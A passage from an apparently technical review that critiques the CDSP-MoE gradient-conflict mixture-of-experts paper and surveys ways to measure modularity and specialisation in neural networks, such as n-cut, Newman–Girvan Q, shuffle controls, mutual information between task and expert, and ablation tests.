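A method can compute conflict without labels by comparing the gradients of individual examples. Gan and Lei cite one such method, from *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model* (2024). By their account, it moves tokens with conflicting gradients to other experts. CDSP-MoE instead changes which weights the experts use.

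*Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) describes a method that needs no task labels and divides the data before training any experts. The method first fine-tunes a language model on all the data by training an adapter, a small set of added weights. It then computes the gradient of each training instruction, clusters the instructions by these gradients and trains a separate adapter on each cluster. For a new instruction, it computes that instruction's gradient and gives more influence to adapters from clusters with similar gradients.

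*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) applies a similar idea to a trained language model. Two predictions that rely on the same internal module should have similar gradients on that module's weights, while the gradients of predictions that rely on different modules should hardly overlap. The procedure computes the cosine between the gradients for every pair of predictions, then applies spectral clustering, a standard way to find groups in a table of similarities.

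The researchers set the number of clusters in advance, for example at 400, so the procedure returns 400 groups whether or not the model contains 400 modules. It also assumes that each prediction depends on a single module, which the researchers call "likely unrealistic".

These two clustering methods compare all examples on the same weights, so they do not need a router to have separated the examples first. Gradients could plausibly replace task labels this way, but the clusters may not correspond to tasks, and neither method uses a conflict penalty.

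| Method | Are labels used to compare gradients? | Do labels help decide which parameters an example uses or updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | It makes no comparison | Yes |
| *Recon* | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM | Only in the analysis after training | Yes |
| CORTEX | Yes | Yes, during training |
| *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* | No | No |
| CDSP-MoE | No | Yes, in about 90% of training steps |

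### The task ID in CDSP-MoE

Gan and Lei compute conflict between the gradients of experts, which requires no task labels, but their router receives a task ID along with the image.

The CDSP-MoE paper describes the task ID as a weak hint that training should gradually discard, and training randomly masks the ID by replacing it with zeros. The paper's own method section suggests a high masking probability, for example one rising from 0.5 to 0.9, but the experiments used 0.1, according to both the setup description and the hyperparameter list. The router therefore saw the task ID in about 90% of training steps. Even so, the final results table lists CDSP-MoE's routing as "Instruction-Free".

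The main evidence for label-free routing is blind inference, in which Gan and Lei test the trained network with the task ID removed. Most clothing still went to a different expert from the digits and the Japanese characters, so the router must have learned to use the images. But it may have learned the division from the task IDs rather than discovering it in the images. In training steps with an ID, the router could send clothing to one expert, which would then become good at clothing. In steps without an ID, the router would only have to learn to make the same choice from the image. This would be close to ordinary supervised learning, with the task ID as the correct answer.

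The two comparison models don't rule out this explanation. The standard baseline trained with task IDs, and its routing became nearly identical for all three datasets once the IDs were removed. The description mentions masking only for CDSP-MoE. If the baseline never trained with missing IDs, it may have failed for that reason rather than because it lacked a conflict penalty. The other baseline never received IDs, so it differs from CDSP-MoE in its labels as well as in the penalty. A standard baseline trained with 10% masking would have been a fairer comparison.

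The IDs distinguish the three datasets but don't indicate that any two belong together. Yet by the end of training, the router sent the digits and the Japanese characters to mostly the same experts. Gan and Lei had predicted that it would separate symbols from objects. Earlier in training, the router had grouped the Japanese characters with the clothing, which Gan and Lei attribute to visual complexity. Only three pairings are possible and two already have an explanation, so one run that ends in the predicted pairing is weak evidence that the router found a semantic boundary.

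### Expert gradients are not task gradients

If the router never received an ID, the conflict between experts could reveal the subtasks only when the experts were already receiving different ones. This is circular, because the conflict is supposed to create that separation. In their theoretical appendix, Gan and Lei define conflict between the gradients of two experts but then prove results about the gradients of two tasks, as if each expert had its own task.

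In the published equations, two experts compute the same function of the input on any weights they share, and only the factor that scales each expert's output differs. An image that goes to both experts therefore produces gradients on the shared weights that point in the same direction. If two experts receive the same images in the same proportions, the cosine between their gradients on those weights is 1, even if the datasets conflict strongly. This is an inference from the equations, and the code may differ.

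A simple case shows how much separation the conflict score needs. Take two datasets whose average gradients on the shared weights are equally long and have a cosine of −c. One expert draws a share p of its inputs from the first dataset and the rest from the second, and the other expert does the reverse. Each expert's gradient is then a mixture of the two datasets' gradients. If p is at least one half, the cosine between the experts is negative only when

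p > ½ (1 + √((1 − c) / (1 + c)))

| Cosine between the datasets | Share of one dataset that each expert needs before they conflict |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 95% |
| −0.32 | 86% |
| −0.50 | 79% |
| −0.80 | 67% |

With a cosine of −0.32 between the datasets' gradients, each expert must already get 86% of its inputs from one dataset before the penalty can detect their conflict. Sampling noise can make the cosine between the experts' gradients negative earlier, but that isn't evidence of conflict between the datasets. In this simple case, the weaker the conflict between two datasets, the more completely the router must separate them before the penalty can help.

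The published settings delay the signal further. Each expert has a learned link to every block of the shared pool of weights, and at any time it uses only the 32 dimensions with the strongest links. It starts out linked most strongly to its own block of 32. So at first no two experts share any weights, and every conflict score is zero.

The router must therefore distinguish between inputs without help from the penalty. Tang and colleagues warn that routing collapses when tokens look alike, because the router has no basis for separating them. They add a loss term that keeps distant parts of an image distinct in the early layers. The three datasets in CDSP-MoE look quite different, so even an untrained router would probably not send every expert the same mixture. The task IDs make separation easier still, because each ID adds the same vector to the router's input for every image in a dataset.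 This favours certain experts for that dataset from the first step.

### Could a small difference grow?

The mechanism could still work despite this circularity, because a small initial difference between experts could grow. An expert that starts out slightly better on clothing could become the clothing expert through the competition that Nowlan and Hinton described, which involves no comparison of gradients. Once the experts' inputs differ enough, the conflict penalty could start to contribute. It would reduce the overlap between the clothing expert's weights and those of the digit experts, each expert would train on a purer set of images, and the router would gain more by sending clothing and digits to different experts. The penalty would then strengthen a division that something else had started, which is a weaker effect than Gan and Lei claim when they say that it breaks the symmetry.

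This feedback, like the conflict score, does not favour tasks over other differences between images. Different seeds might therefore lead to different divisions, unless the datasets differ from each other more than the images within each dataset do.

The simplest experiment still missing is to train CDSP-MoE with a masking probability of 1, so that the router never sees an ID. If clothing still separates from the symbols over several seeds, training does not need the labels. A second set of runs with the penalty switched off would show whether the conflict contributed to the separation.

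Researchers could test for amplification directly by setting the imbalance by hand. They could train without IDs, force the router to give two experts a 55:45, 70:30 or 90:10 mixture of two datasets for a few hundred steps, and then remove the constraint. Each run would have a control run with the same seed but no penalty. If conflict amplifies the imbalance, the experts should separate faster with the penalty than without it. Based on the calculation above, the benefit should appear mainly in the runs with the most unequal start.

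Researchers could also check the order of events by recording, from the first training step, what share of each dataset every expert receives, along with the cosines between experts and between datasets on the same weights. If the shares diverge before any two experts conflict, the penalty cannot have started the division. In CDSP-MoE, researchers would need to take these measurements within the first two epochs, because the combined conflict and regularisation loss had levelled off by the second.

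## How modularity and specialisation are measured

Even if CDSP-MoE separates the three datasets without labels, this does not establish the fourth premise, that the trained network is modular, specialised and interpretable. Researchers measure modularity from the connections between units, and specialisation from what the units do when the network processes an input.

### Scoring a division into groups

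Structural measures usually treat a network as a graph. The neurons are the nodes, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them.

One score for a division of the graph into groups is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σₛ W(s) / vol(s)

For each group s, W(s) is the total strength of the links that lead out of the group. vol(s) is the sum of the strengths of all the links at each of the group's nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means the division is modular. Filan and colleagues, in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), explain n-cut as a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the link ends in it with probability proportional to the link's strength, the chance that the link leads out of the group is n-cut divided by the number of groups.

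The other common score is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan defined in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. For a graph with L links of equal strength,

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

where lₛ is the number of links inside group s and dₛ the number of link ends at its nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share to expect there under a null model that cuts every link in half and reconnects the halves at random, so that each node keeps its number of links.

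Take two triangles with a single link between them. There are seven links, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven link ends. So

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.357

and n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If we put all six nodes into one group, Q is zero, because that group would contain every link in the null model too. With g groups of equal size, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g. The limit for two groups is 0.5, so the triangles reach about 70% of it.

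### Modules in random graphs

Researchers rarely know the groups in advance, so they search for the division with the highest Q. Newman and Girvan warned that this search always returns some division, even for a random network.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) calculates how high Q can get by chance. One of its examples is a graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the links, about 8 links fall inside each group. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide the nodes like this, and typically at least one of them has about 36 links inside each group. In that division, 63% of the links are inside groups, compared with 14% under the null model, so Q is about 0.49. This is higher than the score of the two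 triangles, although the graph has no structure.

The Q of the best division therefore means little until we compare it with the best Q of similar random graphs. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) gives 0.3 to 0.4 as the range for clear groups in practice, but notes that the maximum Q usually rises with network size.

### Why layers and weights cause trouble

The null model behind Q allows a link between any two nodes, but neurons in an ordinary layered network connect only to the layers directly before and after their own. Suppose a network has six layers of equal width, with every neuron linked equally strongly to every neuron in the next layer. Nothing distinguishes the neurons within a layer, so there are no modules in any useful sense. But if we cut the network in half between the third and fourth layers, four fifths of the links lie inside the two halves, and Q = 0.8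 − 0.5 = 0.3. This score reflects only the order of the layers. If we instead treat each layer as a group, Q is −0.18, since no link lies inside a layer. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) notes that large negative values can reveal structure in which most links run between groups.

Researchers can change the null model to suit the graph. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) mentions versions of Q for directed graphs and for graphs with two kinds of node. A neural network would need a null model that allows links only between neighbouring layers.

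A few very large weights can produce apparent groups even if they sit in random places, because the usual null model treats a strong link as a bundle of weak ones that could each go elsewhere. The graph also leaves out the sign of each weight. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten can change both Q and n-cut without changing any output of the network.

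### Shuffling the weights

Filan and colleagues control for the layers and the large weights by comparing each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, pruned 90% of the weights, and used spectral clustering to divide each network into four groups with a low n-cut. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again, 320 times per network. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights but puts them in random positions. If training left no structure in the positions of the weights, a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled copies in about one of 321 cases.

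They trained ten networks for each condition. Some used dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training.

| Training data | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
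| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Random images, labels memorised | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Random images, labels not learned | No | 0 of 10 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

Without dropout, all the Fashion-MNIST networks, about two thirds of the MNIST networks and one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were more modular than all their shuffled versions. Five other CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their shuffled versions.

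On Fashion-MNIST, the differences between trained and shuffled networks are reliable but small. Dividing n-cut by four gives the chance that a link leads out of its group, which is 47% for the trained networks and 50% for the shuffled ones. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The random images are the most informative case for CDSP-MoE. Their pixels and labels were both random, so there were no subtasks to find. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. With 3,000, the networks without dropout memorised the labels and became as clusterable as those trained on clothing. A low n-cut relative to shuffles is therefore evidence that the network has learned something, but it doesn't show that the groups correspond to tasks.

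Shuffling all the weights also evens out the number of links per neuron. After training, some neurons have many remaining links and others few, and this alone could make a network differ from its shuffles. Filan and colleagues therefore also shuffled only the nonzero weights, so that every neuron kept its links but not their strengths. The trained networks they show were still more clusterable than these shuffles. Shuffling only the nonzero weights also left networks more clusterable than shuffling all of them, so which links survive pruning contributes to clusterability too.

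The group later replaced this paper with two others. One of them, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, from relative clusterability, which compares the n-cut with those of shuffled networks. The distinction matters because, in networks of fully connected layers, penalising large weights increased absolute clusterability before pruning but reduced relative clusterability. An n-cut can also be low merely because a few neurons have become disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained the networks that scored almost zero for this reason.

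They also tested whether separable tasks make networks more clusterable. They placed two images side by side and, in one version, trained the network to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers, which requires recognising each image separately. In the other version, both images came from the same class and the network only had to name it. The networks that had to add were more clusterable than the others relative to their shuffles, but not in absolute terms. The results were ambiguous when Filan and colleagues trained networks on a simple mixture of two datasets, which is closer to the CDSP-MoE experiment.

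Developers can also train for the score directly. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that makes a small network easier to divide, and the network became more clusterable in both senses with little loss of accuracy. However, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterable weights reduced accuracy and that the resulting modules did not take on meaningful roles in the task. Researchers need to measure the modules' activity to find out what roles they have.

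### What units respond to and what they affect

Specialisation has no standard measure. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's definition of modules. Two of its conditions are easy to measure. A module should respond only to certain kinds of input, which researchers can test by recording activity, and damage to one module should not impair the others, which they can test by ablation.

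Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, look for modules in the activity of single units, without deciding in advance what the modules should do. They score how similar each pair of units in a layer is, treat the scores as link strengths, and search for the division with the highest Q. One of their scores is the absolute covariance of two units' activities hᵢ and hⱼ over many inputs:

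Sᵢⱼ = |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

One way to measure how closely two units are related is by how strongly their activities vary together, whether they rise and fall together or one consistently rises when the other falls. Lange and colleagues call this an upstream measure, because it depends on how the units respond to inputs. A downstream measure depends on how the units affect the outputs or the loss. One example is the absolute value of the average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, which is large if the effect of one unit on the loss L depends strongly on the activity of the other.

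Lange and colleagues trained 249 small networks on MNIST and scored the similarity of their units in eight ways. Four scores were upstream, based on what the units respond to, and four were downstream, based on how the units affect the answer. Upstream scores mostly agreed with each other about which units belong together, and so did downstream scores, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. So two units that respond to the same images need not have similar effects on the answer. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the digits may not have a natural division into subtasks. If so, the disagreement might be smaller on a mixture of datasets. Even so, anyone who claims to have found functional modules in a network needs to specify whether the units in a module share similar responses or similar effects.

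The same experiments may explain the effect of dropout in the shuffling studies. Dropout increased Q more than any other regularisation tested, while the number of clusters hardly changed. The units within each cluster had become near copies of each other, probably because a copy can replace a unit that dropout switches off. The higher Q here reflects more redundancy, which has little to do with division of labour. Lange and colleagues also doubt that the null model behind Q suits similarity scores, since it comes from graphs with random links. They compared their results with 500 untrained networks, which is a more direct control.

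### Mutual information between task and expert

In a mixture of experts, the groups are known and the router's choices are easy to record. Mutual information then measures how much we learn about the task of an input from the expert that processes it. For tasks t and experts e,

I = Σ p(t, e) ln [ p(t, e) / (p(t) p(e)) ]

where p(t, e) is the share of all inputs that belong to task t and go to expert e, while p(t) and p(e) are the shares of the task and the expert overall.

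Suppose there are three equally common tasks and each has its own expert. Then p(t, e) is 1/3 for the three matching pairs and zero otherwise. Each matching pair contributes (1/3) ln [(1/3) / (1/9)] = (1/3) ln 3, and the total is ln 3, or about 1.10. If every task spreads evenly over the experts, p(t, e) equals p(t) p(e) everywhere, so each logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

| Routing of three equally common tasks | Mutual information |
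|---|---|
| One expert per task, chosen from the image | 1.10 |
| One expert per task, chosen by looking up the task ID | 1.10 |
| The same lookup router after the task ID is removed | 0 |
| Digits and Japanese characters share an expert, clothing has its own | 0.64 |
| Every task spreads evenly over all experts | 0 |

A router that only looks up the task ID scores as high on mutual information as one that recognises the images. Researchers therefore need to measure it under blind inference, where the task ID is withheld and the lookup router sends every image to the same place. A router that learned the division from task IDs during training can still score high on this test.

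The grouping a theory predicts also doesn't always score highest. The one Gan and Lei expected, with both kinds of symbols together, would score only 0.64. Mutual information, like the conflict score, can't be negative, so chance variation raises its average. With eight equally used experts and three tasks, a router whose choices don't depend on the task would still average about 0.05 in batches of 128 images.

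Mutual information also describes only the router. If three experts were exact copies, the router could still send each task to a different one, giving a mutual information of ln 3. This could happen in CDSP-MoE, where experts can use the same shared weights. To find out whether the experts differ, researchers have to examine the experts' weights or remove experts.

### Task-relevant units and ablation

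One way to compare tasks inside a network is to find the units or weights that matter most for each task and measure how much these sets overlap. Ding and colleagues did this with the neurons that training had changed most. The overlap should be compared with what chance would produce. If each set were a random 10% of the units, about 10% of one set would also be in the other, so sets of that size show separation only if their overlap is clearly below 10%.

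Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, find the relevant weights by training a mask. The weights stay fixed, and the training only chooses which 5% of them to keep so that the network can still do one subtask. If M(n, k) is the share of the kept weights for subtask k that lie in module n, the specialisation of module n in a network with two modules and two subtasks is

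[M(n, own) − M(n, other)] / [M(n, own) + M(n, other)]

The specialisation score ranges from −1 to 1. If a module contains 80% of the weights kept for its own subtask and 20% of those kept for the other, its specialisation is 0.6. Masks need a control because they can find subnetworks that perform well even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman confirmed that their masks worked much better in trained networks than in random ones.

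Ablation tests more directly whether a network needs a module. The selective lesion score from the CORTEX experiments is the damage to the module's own task minus the average damage to the other tasks, so very different modules can get the same score. A module whose removal raises the loss by 0.5 on its own task and 0.4 on the others scores 0.1, as does one whose removal raises it by 0.1 on its own task and not at all on the others. Only the second module is specialised, since the first is important for all the tasks. It is therefore better to report both the damage to the module's own task and the average damage to the others.

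Removing any large group of neurons does some damage, so the effect of removing a module should be compared with that of removing random groups of the same size. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan and colleagues clustered a Fashion-MNIST network into ten modules and disabled the part of each module that lay in one layer. They called a part important if it made up at least 5% of the layer, if disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if it did more damage than disabling 100 random groups of equal size from the same layer. Some parts met all three conditions, but many did not. They recorded only overall accuracy, so the test shows that some parts matter but not what they do.

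When researchers remove an expert from a mixture of experts, they also have to decide what happens to its inputs. If the router sends them to the next best expert, the test shows whether another expert can take over. If the router doesn't reassign them, the test shows how much the network relied on the removed expert's output. A redundant expert could look unimportant in the first test and essential in the second.

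### Separate wiring, shared function

These measures can disagree, and Béna and Goodman built a network to find out when. In the 2021 version it has two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half receives an image of one digit, and the network has to report one of the two digits. Which one depends on whether both are odd or both even, or whether they differ in this respect. Every neuron connects to all the others in its half, and a fraction p of the possible links between the halves exists. The modularity of this division is

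Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]

The task seems ideal for specialisation, because each half could recognise its own digit and send the other half only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

But the halves specialised strongly only when they were almost disconnected. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49 (the maximum is 0.5). One tested how well each half could identify either digit, and the other tested how much each half's activity depended on each digit. The mask measure rose earlier, but not by much until Q reached about 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35 could therefore have little or no specialisation.

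Part of the explanation is that Q is a poor scale for this purpose. Even at a Q of 0.35, where the maximum is 0.5, p is about 0.18. Each neuron therefore receives signals from about 18 neurons in the other half, on average, though one link could carry all the information the task requires. The experiment shows that a network with a Q many researchers would call modular can still have ample connections for its halves to share their work, not that wiring is irrelevant to function.

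The 2025 study reports the same result for smaller modules of 25 neurons, using ablation as one of the measures. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4. It also depended on the data and on the modules' capacity. When the two digits tended to be the same, the halves did not specialise, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. When both halves received both images, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on their size. They specialised when a single half was too small to recognise both digits.

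These experiments also reveal a weakness in one of the measures. Béna and Goodman tested what each half of the network had computed by training a new output layer to read the digit from that half's activity. With direct access to all the neurons, the new layer did very well even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because it was using information from the image that the network had merely passed along. They therefore forced the signal through five neurons, which can carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

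The other weakness is that the measures detect specialisation only in the subtasks the researchers have listed. In some versions of the network, one half often made all the decisions while the other supplied information. The deciding half could predict both digits, which lowered its specialisation score, even though, as Béna and Goodman point out, deciding and informing are also a division of labour.

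### Separate function, shared wiring

The opposite case needs only two hidden units. Let a network calculate the difference between two numbers, |x₁ − x₂|, with the ReLU units

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and the output h₁ + h₂. All six weights have an absolute value of 1. In the graph, both hidden units connect equally strongly to both inputs and to the output, so nothing sets them apart. Shuffling the absolute weights would change nothing either. But h₁ is active only when x₁ is larger, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger. If we remove h₁, the output becomes zero for every pair where x₁ is larger and stays correct for all the others. The two units are perfectly specialised, and the whole difference between them is in the signs of their weights, which the graph leaves out.

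Larger networks can do something similar. The networks of Lange and colleagues had fully connected layers, but their units still formed clusters by activity. Béna and Goodman also cite two studies in which specialised functions emerged without a modular structure. Neither a good score nor a bad one (a high n-cut or a low Q) is therefore enough to tell whether a network has specialised.

### What alpha sparsity counts

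Gan and Lei's structural measure for CDSP-MoE is alpha sparsity, the share of links between experts and blocks of the shared weights that have a strength below 0.1. Each link has an entry in a learned table called the topology matrix, and a sigmoid function turns that entry into a strength between 0 and 1. Alpha sparsity starts near zero and levels off at about 0.3. Gan and Lei use it to "quantify the emergence of modular structure", and they interpret the other 70% of the links as alliances between experts whose gradients align.

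Alpha sparsity measures the share of links that training has pruned, regardless of where they are. The matrix has 64 links between eight experts and eight blocks, so an alpha sparsity of 0.3 means that about 19 were pruned. Deleting 19 links at random would give this value without creating modules. Deleting all eight links from two experts and three from a third would give the same value, but the network would have lost experts without dividing the work among the rest. The second case is plausible because Gan and Lei report that four of the eight experts were "effectively marginalized" by the end of training.

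A value of 0.3 means pruning about 19 of the 64 links between experts and blocks, which is too few for most clean divisions. Splitting the eight experts and their own blocks into two groups with no links between them would require pruning 32 links for two groups of four, 30 for groups of five and three, and 24 (37.5%) for groups of six and two. Pruning 19 links could completely separate only a single expert and its block from the others. This is an inference from the published matrix, and the code may differ. The formula for alpha sparsity counts 8 × 256 links instead of 64, but the share is the same if each of the 64 links applies to all 32 dimensions of its block.

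The 70% of links that survive may not be alliances either. Links between an expert and another expert's block start at a strength of about 0.5, so a link that never changed counts the same as one that training strengthened. Under the published settings, many of these links also have no effect on the output. All 32 dimensions in a block have the same link strength, and an expert uses only 32 dimensions at a time, so it uses only its most strongly linked block. Its weaker links are inactive whether their strength is 0.5 or 0.05.

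Gan and Lei could test the structure by searching the matrix for groups and comparing the best division with those of shuffled matrices. The shuffles should keep the links between experts and their own blocks in place, because those links start out strong. Testing separately whether the experts are specialised requires two measurements that Gan and Lei don't report: the mutual information between datasets and experts under blind inference, and how much performance on each dataset drops when an expert is removed.

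### When a module counts as interpretable

Interpreting a specialised module requires describing what it computes well enough to predict what it will do on new inputs and what will go wrong without it. Filan and colleagues concede that their clustering gives "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'", even for clusters that the network clearly needs.

In CDSP-MoE, most pictures of clothing go to expert E7, but calling it the "clothing expert" only restates which dataset the images came from. Pictures of clothing also have larger bright areas than digits, so an expert for images with many bright pixels would receive nearly the same inputs. Testing a shoe drawn in thin lines and a digit that fills most of the image could distinguish the two explanations. If the shoe goes to E7 and the digit does not, this would support the view that E7 specialises in clothing rather than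 in images with many bright pixels.

A description also has to cover what the module does with its inputs. Lange and colleagues found that units which respond to the same images can affect the output differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that whole networks with similar internal activity can produce different outputs. If E7 distinguishes types of clothing, removing it should make the network confuse shirts with coats. If it only detects that an image shows clothing, removing it should make the network mistake clothing for digits or characters but still largely able to tell a shirt from a coat. Researchers should write down such predictions before running the ablation and compare them with those of a simpler description, such as one based on the number of bright pixels.

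In one case, Gan and Lei go beyond naming an expert after a dataset and suggest what it does. Without task IDs, the router sent E0 many of the digits and characters and some of the clothing. Gan and Lei suggest that E0 is a "foundational expert" that encodes simple visual features and serves as a fallback. If so, removing E0 should harm performance on all three datasets, and unfamiliar images should go to E0 more often than to other experts. Until someone checks this, a router that is worse at recognising clothing without an ID would explain the routing equally well.

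## Does conflict cause the modules? The direct evidence

The fifth premise is that the conflict signal, rather than something else in training, produces the modules. Two studies bear on this most directly. Gan and Lei added a conflict penalty to a small network, compared it with two networks that had none, and concluded that conflict is essential. But Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained an ordinary language model, recorded step by step how groups of neurons came to serve particular tasks, and concluded that the modules cannot come from avoiding conflict.

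### Three datasets and three networks

Gan and Lei trained CDSP-MoE for ten passes through the data (epochs) on a mixture of digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The model's eight experts and their shared pool of weights had about 32,000 parameters in total.

The two comparison models were ordinary mixtures of experts with separate weights and a load-balancing loss. One received task IDs during training and the other never did. Final accuracy was 95.14% for the baseline with IDs, 93.92% for the baseline without them and 94.54% for CDSP-MoE.

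By the last epoch, the CDSP-MoE router sent digits and Japanese characters mainly to experts E0 and E5, and clothing mainly to E7. When Gan and Lei removed the task IDs for the blind-inference test, this division stayed largely the same. The main change was that E0, which had received no clothing when the IDs were present, now received a moderate share of it.

In the same test, the baseline trained with IDs stopped dividing the datasets among its experts. With IDs, it had sent clothing to expert 2. Without IDs, the router stopped using expert 2 and favoured experts 4 and 6 for all three datasets, in nearly identical proportions.

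The baseline that never received IDs routed inputs the same way in the test as in training, but it did not separate clothing from symbols. It sent 34% of the clothing and 24% of the digits to E0, and 20% of the clothing and 28% of the digits to E6.

### The argument that conflict is necessary

Gan and Lei argue by elimination. They rule out the task IDs because CDSP-MoE kept its division when the IDs were removed, while the baseline trained with IDs lost its own. They also rule out the possibility that the images were so different that any router would separate them, because the baseline without IDs had only the images to go by and failed to keep clothing apart. That leaves something in the design of CDSP-MoE, and the conflict penalty is the main new part of that design.

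The course of the training run seems to support them. At epoch 2 the router still grouped the Japanese characters with the clothing, perhaps because both are visually dense. It grouped the characters with the digits only later, while the penalty was in force, so the final division was not simply the router's first response to how the images look. The division also didn't reduce accuracy much, as CDSP-MoE finished 0.6 percentage points behind the baseline that had IDs.

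This argument is stronger than a demonstration of CDSP-MoE alone, because the baseline without IDs addresses the most obvious objection, that the datasets separate on their own. But an argument by elimination requires networks that differ only in the factor being tested.

### What differs between the networks

| | Baseline with IDs | Baseline without IDs | CDSP-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task ID during training | Yes, with no masking described | Never | In about 90% of steps |
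| Experts' weights | Separate | Separate | Drawn from a shared pool |
| Load-balancing loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conflict penalty | No | No | Yes |
| L1 penalty on the topology matrix | No | No | Yes |
| Final accuracy | 95.14% | 93.92% | 94.54% |
| Final loss | 0.1408 | 0.1722 | 0.1469 |

The L1 penalty adds a small term to the loss for each entry of the topology matrix, proportional to the entry's absolute value, which pulls all entries towards zero.

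The baseline with IDs may have failed the blind test only because it lacked training without them. CDSP-MoE's training hid the ID 10% of the time over ten epochs, which gave its router the equivalent of one full epoch without IDs.

The baseline without IDs is the more important comparison, and it differs from CDSP-MoE in all of the first five rows. The difference in the first row could explain the result on its own, since the CDSP-MoE router may have learned the division from the IDs.

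The load-balancing loss could also explain some of the mixing. With three equally large datasets and eight equally busy experts, each dataset would fill two and two-thirds experts, so at least two experts would have to process more than one dataset. The loss would also penalize a clean division in which one expert handles most of the clothing, because the load would be unbalanced. Gan and Lei blame this loss for forcing different datasets to share experts. If they are right, removing the loss might separate the datasets better without any conflict penalty.

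Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the routing they report. They say that a few experts dominate the network, but also that the load-balancing loss forces it to spread inputs evenly. An even spread would give each expert 12.5% of the inputs, but E0 received 24% of the digits and 34% of the clothing, so the loss was evidently too weak to enforce one.

The accuracies don't isolate the penalty's effect either. They rise with the share of training steps in which each network had task IDs, which was zero for one network, about 90% for another, and 100% for the third. The final losses follow the same order. The accuracy gap between CDSP-MoE and the baseline without IDs is 0.62 percentage points, and that baseline's loss rose again around epochs 8 and 9, so stopping a little earlier or later might have changed the gap. Gan and Lei report one value per network, with no spread over seeds,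 and don't say whether they measured accuracy on training or held-out images.

Gan and Lei report no run of CDSP-MoE with the weight of the conflict penalty set to zero and everything else unchanged, which would isolate the effect of the penalty. They claim an advantage over DeepSeek-MoE and LoRA but describe no experiments with either. They also don't compare CDSP-MoE with the method in *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model*, which uses conflict to redirect tokens. That comparison could have shown whether it helps to let conflict change the experts' weights instead of the routing.

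### The order of events

In the published loss, the conflict penalty depends only on the topology matrix and on gradients that training has already computed and stored, so it can affect the router only indirectly, by changing which weights the experts use. If the penalty moved the Japanese characters from the clothing group to the digit group, we would expect the links to change first and the routing to follow.

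The timing does not fit this well. Gan and Lei report that the combined conflict and L1 loss was steady from epoch 2 and that their measures of structure had levelled off by epoch 3. The Japanese characters were still grouped with the clothing at epoch 2 and had joined the digits by epoch 9. So at least some of the regrouping they call semantic seems to have happened while the structure was changing little.

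The average can stay steady while individual links change, and alpha sparsity, the share of links with a strength below 0.1, kept fluctuating. The characters might also have moved just after epoch 2, while some links were still settling. But the router kept learning from the classification loss throughout, and that could have moved the characters even without the penalty.

### Four strong experts

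Gan and Lei also treat the final state of the topology matrix as evidence. Only four of the eight experts (E0, E2, E5 and E7) still had a strong link, above 0.8, to their own block of weights. They call this an oligarchy and conclude that the conflict and L1 penalties led CDSP-MoE to the smallest set of parameters it needed.

However, the conflict penalty does not act on the links that make up the oligarchy, which are each expert's link to its own block. In the published loss, the penalty is a sum over pairs of different experts, and it penalises only the link from one expert to the other's block.

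The L1 penalty does act on them. Its weight is 0.0001, so its gradient on each nonzero entry is 0.0001 in size, however large the entry is. Even a gradient this small, if it is steady, moves an entry by about the full learning rate at every step, because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its own recent size. The learning rate for the topology matrix is 0.05.

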